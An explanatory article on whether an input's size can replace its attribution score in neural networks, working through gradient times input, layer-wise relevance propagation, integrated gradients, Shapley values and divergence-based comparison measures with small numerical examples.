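# Can the size of an input stand in for its attribution score?

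## What it would mean for input size to replace an attribution score

An attribution score measures how much one input of a neural network contributed to one particular output. Researchers compute these scores to find out what a network relied on when it labelled a photograph or forecast a storm. The computation takes extra work and some kind of access to the network, so skipping it is tempting. Anyone who has the input data already has the size of every input. If the largest inputs also contributed the most to the output, researchers could identify the most important inputs from the data alone.

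### Networks, scores and sizes

A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic steps. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes it as a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network uses the same procedure to turn any list of input numbers into an output.

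An attribution method takes one such list and the output it led to, and returns one score per input. The scores describe only that prediction, so a pixel in the corner of a photograph can have a large score in one picture and zero in the next, even with the same weights. An input that pushed the output down can have a negative score. Users of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, call their scores relevance scores.

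Input magnitude, or size, is the absolute value of an input as the network receives it, often after engineers have rescaled the data. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that zero represents the average state for normalised inputs. A large magnitude therefore marks an unusual value, high or low. In a place where the temperature is nearly always 30 degrees, for example, a reading of 30 degrees would reach the network as a number close to zero.

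### Sensitivity and contribution

People mean at least two things when they say that an input matters. Sensitivity is the gradient, or how much the output changes when the input changes by a small fixed amount. Contribution is how much of the output comes from the input having its present value instead of a reference value, often zero, that represents the input being absent. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. In their example, sensitivity measures what would make the image more or less of a car, while contribution measures something more basic, which is what makes it a car.

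A network can be very sensitive to an input that contributes nothing to its output. Suppose an input has a weight of 6 and a present value of zero. Each unit added to it would raise the output by 6, but at zero it adds nothing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models: a model can be sensitive to the input at some position in a sentence, but that position's importance for the prediction depends on the input actually there.

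An input can also account for the entire output while its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) has an example with a single input, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, a small change in the input doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. But raising the input from a reference value of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

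A third example, from *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), has two inputs and the output sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). When both inputs are zero, the output is 0 + 1 = 1. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so only x₁ matters by sensitivity. By contribution, only x₂ matters, because the cosine term supplies the whole output. This assumes a reference value at which the cosine is zero. If the reference value is zero instead, both inputs are already at it and neither contributes anything. Size cannot distinguish the inputs, because both have magnitude zero.

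Mamalakis and colleagues add that sensitivity and contribution have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output. Magnitude is measured in units of input, which is a reason to doubt that it can replace an attribution score. Suppose a house-price model receives a floor area of 100 square metres. If the area is converted to square feet and its weight is reduced to match, the input grows to about 1,076, but the predicted price and the area's contribution to it stay the same.

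Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the computation. Nobody can observe a network's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

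### Three inputs, worked by hand

Take a model with no hidden layers, whose output is just a weighted sum of three inputs. The inputs are 10, 5 and 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 6, and the reference value is zero throughout. The contributions are then

- 10 × 0.1 = 1
- 5 × 0.4 = 2
- 1 × 6 = 6

and the output is 9. The smallest input supplies two thirds of the output and the largest supplies a ninth. Someone who ranked these inputs by size would get the order exactly backwards. If all three weights were 0.5 instead, the contributions would be 5, 2.5 and 0.5, and ranking by size would give the right order.

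The scores in this example are hard to dispute. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any attribution method that meets a few basic conditions must score each input to a linear model as its value times its gradient, which for a weighted sum is its weight. One of these conditions is that the scores add up to the change in output from the reference. The scores also predict the effect of removing inputs. Setting the third input to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the second to zero as well lowers it by another 2.

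Attribution is harder in deep networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) includes a proof that the scores from the methods it compares predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs if and only if the model behaves linearly. When inputs interact, one number per input can't describe their combined effect. The three-input model is therefore about the easiest case for an attribution score, and size still fails there because the weights are unequal, not because of depth or complexity.

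### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Size can replace the score" could mean several things, some much stronger than others. The strongest claim is proportionality, which means that an input twice as large has twice the score. The ranking claim is that sorting the inputs by size gives the same order as sorting them by score. The top-input claim is only that the largest input also has the highest score. The decision claim is that a person who looks at sizes ends up doing the same thing as a person who looks at scores.

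We can use the three-input model to distinguish them. In the table below, the inputs are always 10, 5 and 1, and we must choose two to protect against tampering. If we chose by size, we would always protect the first two.

| Weights | Contributions | Proportional to size? | Same ranking? | Same top input? | Same two protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
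| 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5, 0.1, 2 | 5, 0.5, 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.4, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.1, 0.4, 6 | 1, 2, 6 | no | no | no | no |

If size is proportional to the attribution score, it ranks the inputs correctly, and if it ranks them correctly, it picks the right top input, but neither converse holds. The decision claim neither implies nor follows from picking the right top input. With weights of 0.4, 1 and 1, size leads to the right pair despite picking the wrong top input, and with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 2, it leads to the wrong pair despite picking the right top input.

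All the contributions in the table are positive, but contributions can also be negative. A magnitude has no sign, so it cannot show whether an input raised or lowered the output. At best, size could replace the absolute value of a score. Losing the sign would matter to people who use these tools. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attribution methods, and 19 said that the direction of an input's contribution was critical information.

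In the same interviews, 21 of the 25 participants relied above all on the set of top inputs, typically the top five to ten, and 18 also paid close attention to their order. Hardly anyone cared about matching the raw numbers, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. The sample is small and comes from technology and financial companies in the United States, but it suggests that a wrong set of top inputs would trouble most users, while a failure of proportionality alone would not.

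Evidence against one claim may not count against another. Comparing how scores and sizes are distributed over the inputs tests proportionality, since the two distributions match only if each input's share of the total score equals its share of the total size. A rank correlation tests the ranking claim. Experiments in which researchers build the right answer into the data suit the top-input claim. Altering the inputs and observing the output comes closest to testing the decision claim, because an attacker or an engineer cares about the damage, not the score.

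Any single measure of agreement would have been misleading when Higgs and colleagues compared attribution methods. They trained a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, and derived reference scores from the system's equations. They then measured agreement on the scores' signs, the most influential variable, the ranking of variables and the scores' magnitudes. Some attribution methods use a reference value chosen by the user, while others have one built in. When methods of one kind were compared with physical reference scores derived for the other, sign agreement was still between 0.65 and 0.76, but the correlation between magnitudes was only 0.19 to 0.33. They also note that a method can recover the ranking well but be inconsistent about the top variable if the leading two are nearly tied.

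### Why the shortcut appeals

Input size is an appealing substitute for an attribution score partly because it captures one of the two things that make an input relevant. For the simplest kind of network, Montavon and colleagues show that an input's relevance is the product of its sensitivity and its value, so an input is relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. Size captures only the input's presence, but that would nearly be enough if the network reacted about equally to every input.

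The other part is the computation required. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed attribution methods on film reviews, using a language model with 8 billion parameters. Multiplying each input by its gradient took 0.63 seconds per review. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many points between a reference and the input, took 6.45 seconds, and value zeroing, which needs many separate runs of the model, took 45.2 seconds. Methods like integrated gradients require too much computation to be practical on a model with a trillion parameters, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

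When a model's internals are inaccessible, the usual way to estimate attribution is to alter the input repeatedly and record the model's answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that one such method, LIME, takes 1,000 queries for a single prompt of about 15 sentences. Input sizes can be measured without running a model.

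These savings are limited, though. When the model's weights are available, the fastest attribution scores take under a second to compute. Input size is little help with a closed language model, because a word has no size until the model converts it into numbers. Size is most useful as a substitute when the inputs are measured quantities and the weights are unavailable.

Mobile phone traffic fits that description. Operators use neural networks to forecast the load on their base stations (the masts that phones connect to) and set aside capacity accordingly. In *Spotting Deep Neural Network Vulnerabilities in Mobile Traffic Forecasting*, Moghadas, Fiandrino and colleagues (2023) asked which masts most influence a forecast, because injecting extra traffic at a few of them might be enough to distort it. The busiest masts are the obvious guess. Guessing by size makes more sense here than it would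 for house prices, because every input is a traffic volume and a mast with no traffic is a natural reference.

Moghadas and colleagues concluded in their 2023 paper that traffic volumes cannot be a proxy for relevance. In a follow-up, *DEEXP*, Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) called it a "naive presumption" that traffic load identifies the vulnerable masts. The 2023 conclusion was based on a comparison of the distributions of scores and volumes, which bears most directly on whether scores are proportional to volumes. The two distributions could be quite different even if the busiest mast were still the most relevant one.

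## What the formulas of attribution methods imply

Whether the largest input is also the most relevant one depends on both the network and how the attribution score is defined. Many common scores multiply the input's value by a second number that comes from the network. Using size alone leaves out this second number. The formulas therefore show, before anyone trains a model, when size should work as a substitute for the score and when it should fail.

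### Three formulas

Let f(x) be the output for the inputs x₁ to xₙ. The simplest score is gradient times input:

score of input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The second factor, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the gradient of the output with respect to input i. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) derives the formula from a straight-line approximation that follows the network's slope at the current input to an input of all zeros. The approximation leaves out the output at zero and any error from treating a curve as a line, so the scores may not add up to the actual change in output.

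Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. The total of unit j is zⱼ = Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ, where xₖ are the values from the layer below, wₖⱼ the weights and bⱼ an added constant called a bias. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic LRP rule passes this much of it to input i:

xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ × Rⱼ

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the relevance of the output is the output itself. A unit that feeds several others receives a share of each one's relevance. Programmers usually add a tiny number ε to the denominator of each share to avoid dividing by zero, and this version is called ε-LRP.

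Integrated gradients needs an explicit reference value xᵢ′ for each input:

score of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the reference (α = 0) to the present input (α = 1).

On a linear model with a reference of zero, these three formulas give the same scores. Suppose f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

- The gradient for input i is wᵢ, so gradient times input is wᵢxᵢ.
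- For LRP, the model is a single unit whose total and relevance are both f(x). They cancel, which leaves xᵢwᵢ.
- For integrated gradients, the gradient is wᵢ at every point on the line, so its average is also wᵢ and the score is again wᵢxᵢ.

The three-input model with contributions of 1, 2 and 6 would therefore get those scores from all three methods.

### What changes in deep networks

The formulas can also agree in deep networks. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that ε-LRP equals gradient times input if all the nonlinear units are rectified linear units (ReLUs) and ε is negligibly small. A ReLU passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero.

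Their proof rewrites LRP as gradient times input, with each unit's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its total input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the total input is positive and both 0 when it is negative, so the two methods produce the same scores. Biases do not change this result, because LRP gives them a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the inputs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence from a series expansion of each method.

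Integrated gradients also requires a network without biases and a reference of zero. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) gives the proof. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles every unit's weighted sum, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore the same all the way from zero to the present input, and averaging it along the way does not change it. Ordinary networks do have biases, though Hesse and colleagues found that removing them had surprisingly little effect on accuracy in two application areas.

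A small network shows the difference biases make. It has two inputs, 4 and 1, and two ReLUs. Unit A receives the sum of the inputs, unit B receives twice the second input, and the output is A + B. Without biases, A is 5, B is 2 and the output is 7. LRP passes relevance of 5 to A and 2 to B. It then splits A's relevance into 4 for the first input and 1 for the second, and passes all of B's to the second input, so the inputs score 4 and 3. Adding a bias of −4 to unit A lowers A to 1 and the output to 3.

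| Method | Scores without a bias | Scores with a bias of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| Basic LRP rule | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 4 and 3 | 0.8 and 2.2 |
| Drop in output after setting the input to zero | 4 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

With the bias, unit A stays off until the inputs reach 80% of their actual values. Integrated gradients therefore counts A's slope for only the last fifth of the line. Gradient times input uses the slope at the end of the line, where A is on, and its scores add up to 7 even though the output is 3. The largest input has the highest score by gradient times input and by LRP, but not by integrated gradients or by removal. So whether the largest input is also the highest-scoring one can depend on the attribution method.

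LRP is less reliable with other kinds of unit. A sigmoid unit, for example, outputs 0.5 when its total is zero, so the ratio of output to total becomes enormous when the total is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrated its scores on a few inputs and failed to produce meaningful attributions. If size disagreed with LRP in such a network, LRP could easily be the one that was wrong.

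The equivalence also does not hold for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they multiply intermediate values together and rescale them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that LRP in a transformer is still a form of gradient times input, but with a modified gradient. The standard version treats the attention weights and the rescaling factors as constants during the backward pass.

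The modification matters a great deal. Arras and colleagues used sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). For the smallest GPT-2 model, it was 26% of the time with plain gradient times input, 28% with random scores, and 74% with LRP. For a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters, the rates were 37% with plain gradient times input, 24% with random scores, and 88% with AttnLRP, a newer LRP variant. The test assumes that the model uses the subject to choose the verb. If it does, multiplying by the ordinary gradient does little to make size a better attribution score in a transformer.

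### When size predicts the ranking

Ignoring signs, gradient times input is a product of two magnitudes. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log|score| = log|input| + log|gradient|

Let s_x be the standard deviation of log|input| across the inputs, and s_g that of log|gradient|. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that knowing how large an input is says nothing about its gradient. The variance of the log score is then s_x² + s_g², and the covariance between log size and log score is s_x². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

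correlation = s_x² / (s_x × √(s_x² + s_g²)) = s_x / √(s_x² + s_g²)

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. If both logarithms follow a bell curve, the correlation also determines how often size puts a randomly chosen pair of inputs in the same order as their attribution scores.

| Spread of size compared with spread of gradient | Correlation of log size and log score | Pairs that size puts in the right order |
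|---|---|---|
| three times as large | 0.95 | 90% |
| equal | 0.71 | 75% |
| a third as large | 0.32 | 60% |

Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The first row would apply if, say, the inputs typically differed by a factor of 1,000 and the gradients by a factor of 10. Even then, judging by size would get one pair in ten wrong.

If all the gradients are equal, s_g is zero and the correlation is 1. This happens when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists a condition called proportionality, which says that in such cases the scores should be proportional to the inputs if the reference is zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains the condition with an example about investors. If the return depends only on the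 total amount invested, each investor should be paid in proportion to their stake. The paper adds that the condition is less obviously sensible for machine learning than for sharing costs or profits.

A traffic forecaster would meet the condition of equal gradients if its output depended only on the total traffic in the region. The busiest mast would then have the highest score. But a forecaster for one particular mast would probably weight neighbouring masts more heavily than masts across town, which would make the gradients unequal.

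A high correlation between input size and attribution score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. If the inputs vary enough, they dominate the product of input and gradient, whatever the gradient is. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the gradient with random numbers, and the structure of the input still dominated.

The assumption of independence may also fail. If c is the covariance between log size and log gradient, the formula becomes

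correlation = (s_x² + c) / (s_x × √(s_x² + s_g² + 2c))

A negative covariance c means that larger inputs tend to have smaller gradients. Suppose the correlation between log size and log gradient is −0.5 rather than 0. With equal spreads, the correlation between size and score falls from 0.71 to 0.5. If the gradient varies three times as much as size, this correlation falls from 0.32 to −0.19, so larger inputs tend to have lower scores. If size varies three times as much as the gradient, the correlation hardly changes. In general, the correlation between size and score is negative when c is below −s_x².

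Diminishing returns produce a negative covariance. For example, if the output is the sum of the logarithms of the inputs, each gradient is 1/xᵢ, so gradient times input gives every input a score of 1, whether the input is 2 or 1,000.

Size is more reliable at the bottom of the ranking. Zero has no logarithm, so the formulas above don't cover inputs of exactly zero, but with a reference of zero, all three methods give them a score of zero. If no gradient between the reference and the input exceeds some number G, the score can't exceed G times the input's size, so a small enough input can't have a high score. A large input can have any score from zero up to its limit. Someone who knew G could therefore use size to discard inputs, but would still need the gradients to find the top one.

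### Units and zero points

The floor area of a house contributes the same amount to its predicted price whether it is measured in square feet or square metres. Sundararajan and Najmi make this a general requirement, called affine scale invariance, that an input's score should not depend on its units or zero point. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) points out that pounds are no more or less justified than kilograms as a unit of weight.

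When inputs have different units, converting one of them can change which input is largest. If a medical model receives a patient's weight as 70 kilograms and age as 60 years, weight is the larger input. If the weight is converted to stone, it becomes 11 and age is the larger input, but the model's predictions and the inputs' contributions stay the same.

This objection is weak for traffic volumes, because all the inputs share a unit. Changing from gigabytes to megabytes multiplies every mast's volume by 1,000, so the ranking stays the same. The objection applies again if engineers divide each mast's traffic by that mast's maximum, which in effect gives every mast a separate unit.

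Zero points cause a different problem because they also affect gradient times input. Consider a model whose output rises by 2 for every degree Celsius. At 20°C, with a reference of 0°C, temperature contributes 40. In Fahrenheit, the reading is 68, the reference is 32 and the weight is 2/1.8, or about 1.11, so the contribution is still 36 × 1.11 = 40. But gradient times input always uses a reference of zero, so it gives 40 in Celsius and 68 × 1.11, or about 76, in Fahrenheit.

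Integrated gradients avoids this if the reference moves with the data. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves this for a family of methods that includes both Aumann-Shapley, the economists' version of integrated gradients, and Shapley-Shubik, which averages over the orders in which inputs can change.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested the effect of moving the zero point on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The original pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They made a second version of the network for pixels that ran from −1 to 0, and changed the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift in the inputs and w are a unit's weights, the new bias is b − w·m, and the unit's total is

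w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The total is the same as before, and so is everything the network computes from it. Both networks had the same weights, gradients and outputs, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

The shift reverses the ranking by size. The digit's white strokes go from size 1 to 0, and the black background goes from 0 to 1. Gradient times input then gives a white stroke a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. Kindermans and colleagues found that gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a reference of zero each produced different heatmaps for the two networks. Integrated gradients produced identical heatmaps when the reference was a black image, because the value of black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data.

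Shifting the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant also made a false checkerboard appear in the heatmaps, even with a uniform black reference. A reference protects against a shift only if it undergoes the same shift as the data.

The zero-point problem affects size and gradient times input equally, so it is no reason to prefer either. A better version of the shortcut would use the distance from a chosen reference, |xᵢ − xᵢ′|, instead of from zero. This solves the zero-point problem but not the units problem, and it still leaves out the gradient. For raw traffic volumes, this change makes no difference because zero already means no traffic.

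### Adding to an input and removing it

A contribution score doesn't always show how changing an input will affect the output. In a linear model, adding a fixed amount δ to input i changes the output by wᵢδ, where wᵢ is the input's weight, regardless of the input's current size xᵢ. Setting the input to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, which depends on both weight and size.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments and a model of total capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone who put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second would end up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. Yet an extra dollar would add $10 to the total if put in the second investment, compared with $1.05 in the first.

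The same reversal occurs in the three-input model when the weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 2:

| Input | Weight | Effect of adding 1 | Effect of setting to zero | Effect of adding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | +2 | −2 | +0.2 |

A brute-force ranking, made by changing each input in turn, depends on the kind of change. Adding 1 has the largest effect on the smallest input. Setting an input to zero has the largest effect on the largest one, and adding 10% gives the same order because the added amount grows with the input.

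In mobile traffic forecasting, an engineer who wants to know how a forecast would change if a mast reported no traffic should look at weight times size, but an attacker who can inject a fixed volume of traffic should look at weight alone. If size and weight are independent, size has no correlation with the damage from such an attack, even when its correlation with the contribution scores is 0.95.

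In a deep network the effect of a change also depends on its length, because units may switch on or off along the way. The effect of adding δ is δ times the average gradient over that step. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting one input to zero is likewise the input's value times the average gradient as that input alone moves between zero and its present value. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, which is why its scores in the small ReLU network (0.8 and 2.2) differed from the effects of removal (1 and 3).

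Which of these averages is more useful depends on how many inputs change at once. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a zero in the order of their scores. At first the output fell faster with scores from removing single pixels, but after about 20 pixels it fell faster with integrated gradients. They suggest that when the effects of many white pixels overlap, removing any one does little, but removing several together matters.

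### The cost of the missing factor

Gradient times input takes one forward pass to compute the output and one backward pass to compute all the gradients together, however many inputs the network has. LRP also takes one of each. For transformers, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that its version of LRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Arras and colleagues later made it 1.5 to 2 times faster by computing it as a modified gradient times input.

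Integrated gradients takes more computation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends between 20 and 300 gradient calculations to get within 5% of the exact integral, and its experiments with a translation model used 100 to 1,000. The extra computation adds up when a developer needs scores at every step of training, and Hesse and colleagues cite a case where it made training take thirty times as long. In their networks without biases, a single gradient calculation gives the exact integral.

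The most expensive common scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine switching the inputs from their reference values to their present values one at a time, in some order, and recording how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S have their present values. The value for input i is then

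Σ over all sets S without i: |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

With n inputs, this requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs. That is about a million runs for 20 inputs and about a billion for 30. In practice researchers use approximations, such as sampling some of the orders, but each order takes about one run per input.

| Method | Runs needed for n inputs | An image of 100 × 100 pixels |
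|---|---|---|
| Size | none | none |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | one forward and one backward pass | one of each |
| Integrated gradients | typically 20 to 300 gradients | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Setting each input to zero in turn | n + 1 forward passes | 10,001 |
| Shapley values from one sampled order | about n forward passes | about 10,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes | impossible |

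The extra computation doesn't determine which score is right. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Shapley values split the output of 1 equally between the inputs. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to the input of 1, because slightly changing the other input wouldn't change the output. The paper calls the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Ranking the inputs by size puts the input of 3 first, which matches neither method.

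Someone who has the network's weights can compute gradient times input or, in a transformer, LRP with one forward and backward pass, so using size instead saves only that pass. Someone who can run the network but not see its weights can still estimate every gradient by raising each input slightly in turn, which takes n + 1 runs for n inputs. Only someone who can run neither the network nor a good copy of it has to rely on size.

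## How the mismatch between size and score is measured

To test whether size can replace the score in a trained network, a researcher needs the size and score of every input and a measure of how well the two lists match. The result can depend heavily on the measure. Some measures use the values, some use only the order of the inputs, and some use only the top few inputs.

### Turning sizes and scores into shares

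Sizes and scores have different units, so comparing the raw numbers would mean little. Dividing each size by the total size and each score by the total score gives two sets of shares, each adding up to 1. A mast that carries 200 of a region's 1,000 gigabytes has a size share of 0.2. If scores are proportional to sizes, its score share is also 0.2.

Researchers already divide each pixel's score by the total for the image to compare attribution maps with each other. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez Diaz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances* for three networks that recognise people by the area around the eye. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) does the same for networks that screen for diabetic eye disease, then averages the maps within each demographic group to see whether the groups differ.

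Negative scores have to be handled before scores can be converted to shares of a total. Scores of 4, −3 and 1 add up to 2, and dividing by 2 gives 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which are not shares. Setting negative scores to zero gives shares of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, while taking absolute values gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) sets them to zero because it compares heatmaps with records of where people looked, which have no negative values. For a comparison with size, absolute values make more sense. A large input that pushed the output down still had a large effect, and setting its score to zero would make it seem irrelevant.

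When both lists are attribution scores, researchers can compare the signs separately. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) first measures the share of pixels that have opposite signs in two explanations, and excludes attribution methods where this share exceeds 15%. It then correlates the positive scores.

Some rescaling steps change the shares. Stefani and colleagues subtract each map's smallest value before dividing by the total, which would turn size shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. This step preserves the order but changes the proportions, so it would spoil a test of whether scores are proportional to sizes.

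### The measures and the claims they test

Let pᵢ be the size share of input i and qᵢ its score share. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from sizes to scores is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping sizes and scores usually changes the result. The divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an input has some of the size but none of the score. An input with no size adds nothing to the sum, whatever its score.

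The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both sets of shares with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Swapping P and Q does not change JS. Each share in M is at least half the corresponding share in P or Q, so no ratio in the sums exceeds 2, and JS cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

Papers report JS values on several scales. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues use the one above. Stefani and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which raise the maximum to 1, and report 1 minus the divergence as a similarity. Others take the square root of the divergence and call it the JS distance. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) points out that the square root satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two maps is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. A JS divergence of 0.037 in natural logarithms is 0.054 in base 2,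 0.95 as a similarity and 0.19 as a distance.

Pearson's correlation, the covariance divided by both standard deviations, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the sizes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores can have a correlation of 1 with sizes without being proportional to them. For example, size shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a correlation of 1 with score shares of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The largest input is four times as large as the smallest, but its score is only about 1.3 times as high.

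Rank correlations use only the order of the values. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation applied to the ranks. Kendall's is the fraction of input pairs that have the same order by size and by score, minus the fraction that have opposite orders. If size orders 75% of pairs correctly and the rest incorrectly, Kendall's correlation is 0.5.

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring inputs that are also among the k largest. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement, and also define a stricter version, rank agreement, which counts an input only if it has the same rank by size and by score. Overlap with k = 2 is the right measure for someone who wants to protect the two inputs with the highest scores.

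| Measure | Perfect value | What a perfect value shows | What may be true despite a poor value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL and JS divergence | 0 | Scores are proportional to sizes | Same ranking, same top input |
| Pearson's correlation | 1 | Scores rise with size along a straight line | Same ranking, same top input |
| Spearman's and Kendall's correlations | 1 | Same ranking | Same top input |
| Top-k overlap | 1 | Same top k inputs, in any order | Same top input, if k is above 1 |

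### An example with four inputs

Suppose four inputs have size shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and consider three possible sets of scores:

- A: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.000000001
- B: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4
- C: 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01

A and C rank the inputs exactly as size does. B reverses the ranking.

| Measure | A (same order) | B (reversed) | C (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from sizes to scores | 1.75 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
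| KL from scores to sizes | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| JS | 0.037 | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| Pearson | 0.99 | −1 | 0.79 |
| Spearman and Kendall | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By KL from sizes to scores, A is a much worse match than B, although A has the same ranking as size and B has the opposite one. This is because the fourth input contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000000001) = 1.84 to A's sum, while the other three together contribute −0.09. Making that input's score a thousand times smaller would add 0.69 without changing the ranking.

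JS puts A and B in the right order because a nearly empty cell can add only a limited amount to it. But JS doesn't test ranking either, since C has the same ranking as size and a higher JS than B. C's JS is higher because almost all of its score belongs to one input.

The fourth input in A illustrates a general rule. If the KL divergence is K, the smallest share in the second distribution is at most e^(−K). To see why, call that share q_min. Then

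K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ ln(1/qᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ ln(1/q_min) = ln(1/q_min)

The first inequality holds because no pᵢ is above 1, and the second because no qᵢ is below q_min. The last step holds because the pᵢ add up to 1. Rearranging gives q_min ≤ e^(−K).

With n inputs, at least one share is 1/n or less, so the bound on the smallest share adds information only when K is above ln n, which is 1.39 for four inputs and 3.22 for a map of 25 cells. A KL of 10, which is within the range published for mobile traffic forecasters, guarantees that some share in the second distribution is below 0.00005. It doesn't show whether the busiest mast has the highest score.

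A nearly empty cell still violates proportionality. In A, an input with a tenth of the total size has practically none of the score, so assuming proportionality would badly overestimate its score. But the high KL doesn't mean that size picks the wrong top input.

### The value that replaces zero

Attribution scores are often exactly zero. For example, an input to a ReLU network scores zero if it feeds only switched-off units. Programmers add a small constant to the shares in the denominator to keep the KL divergence finite, and the choice of constant can determine the result.

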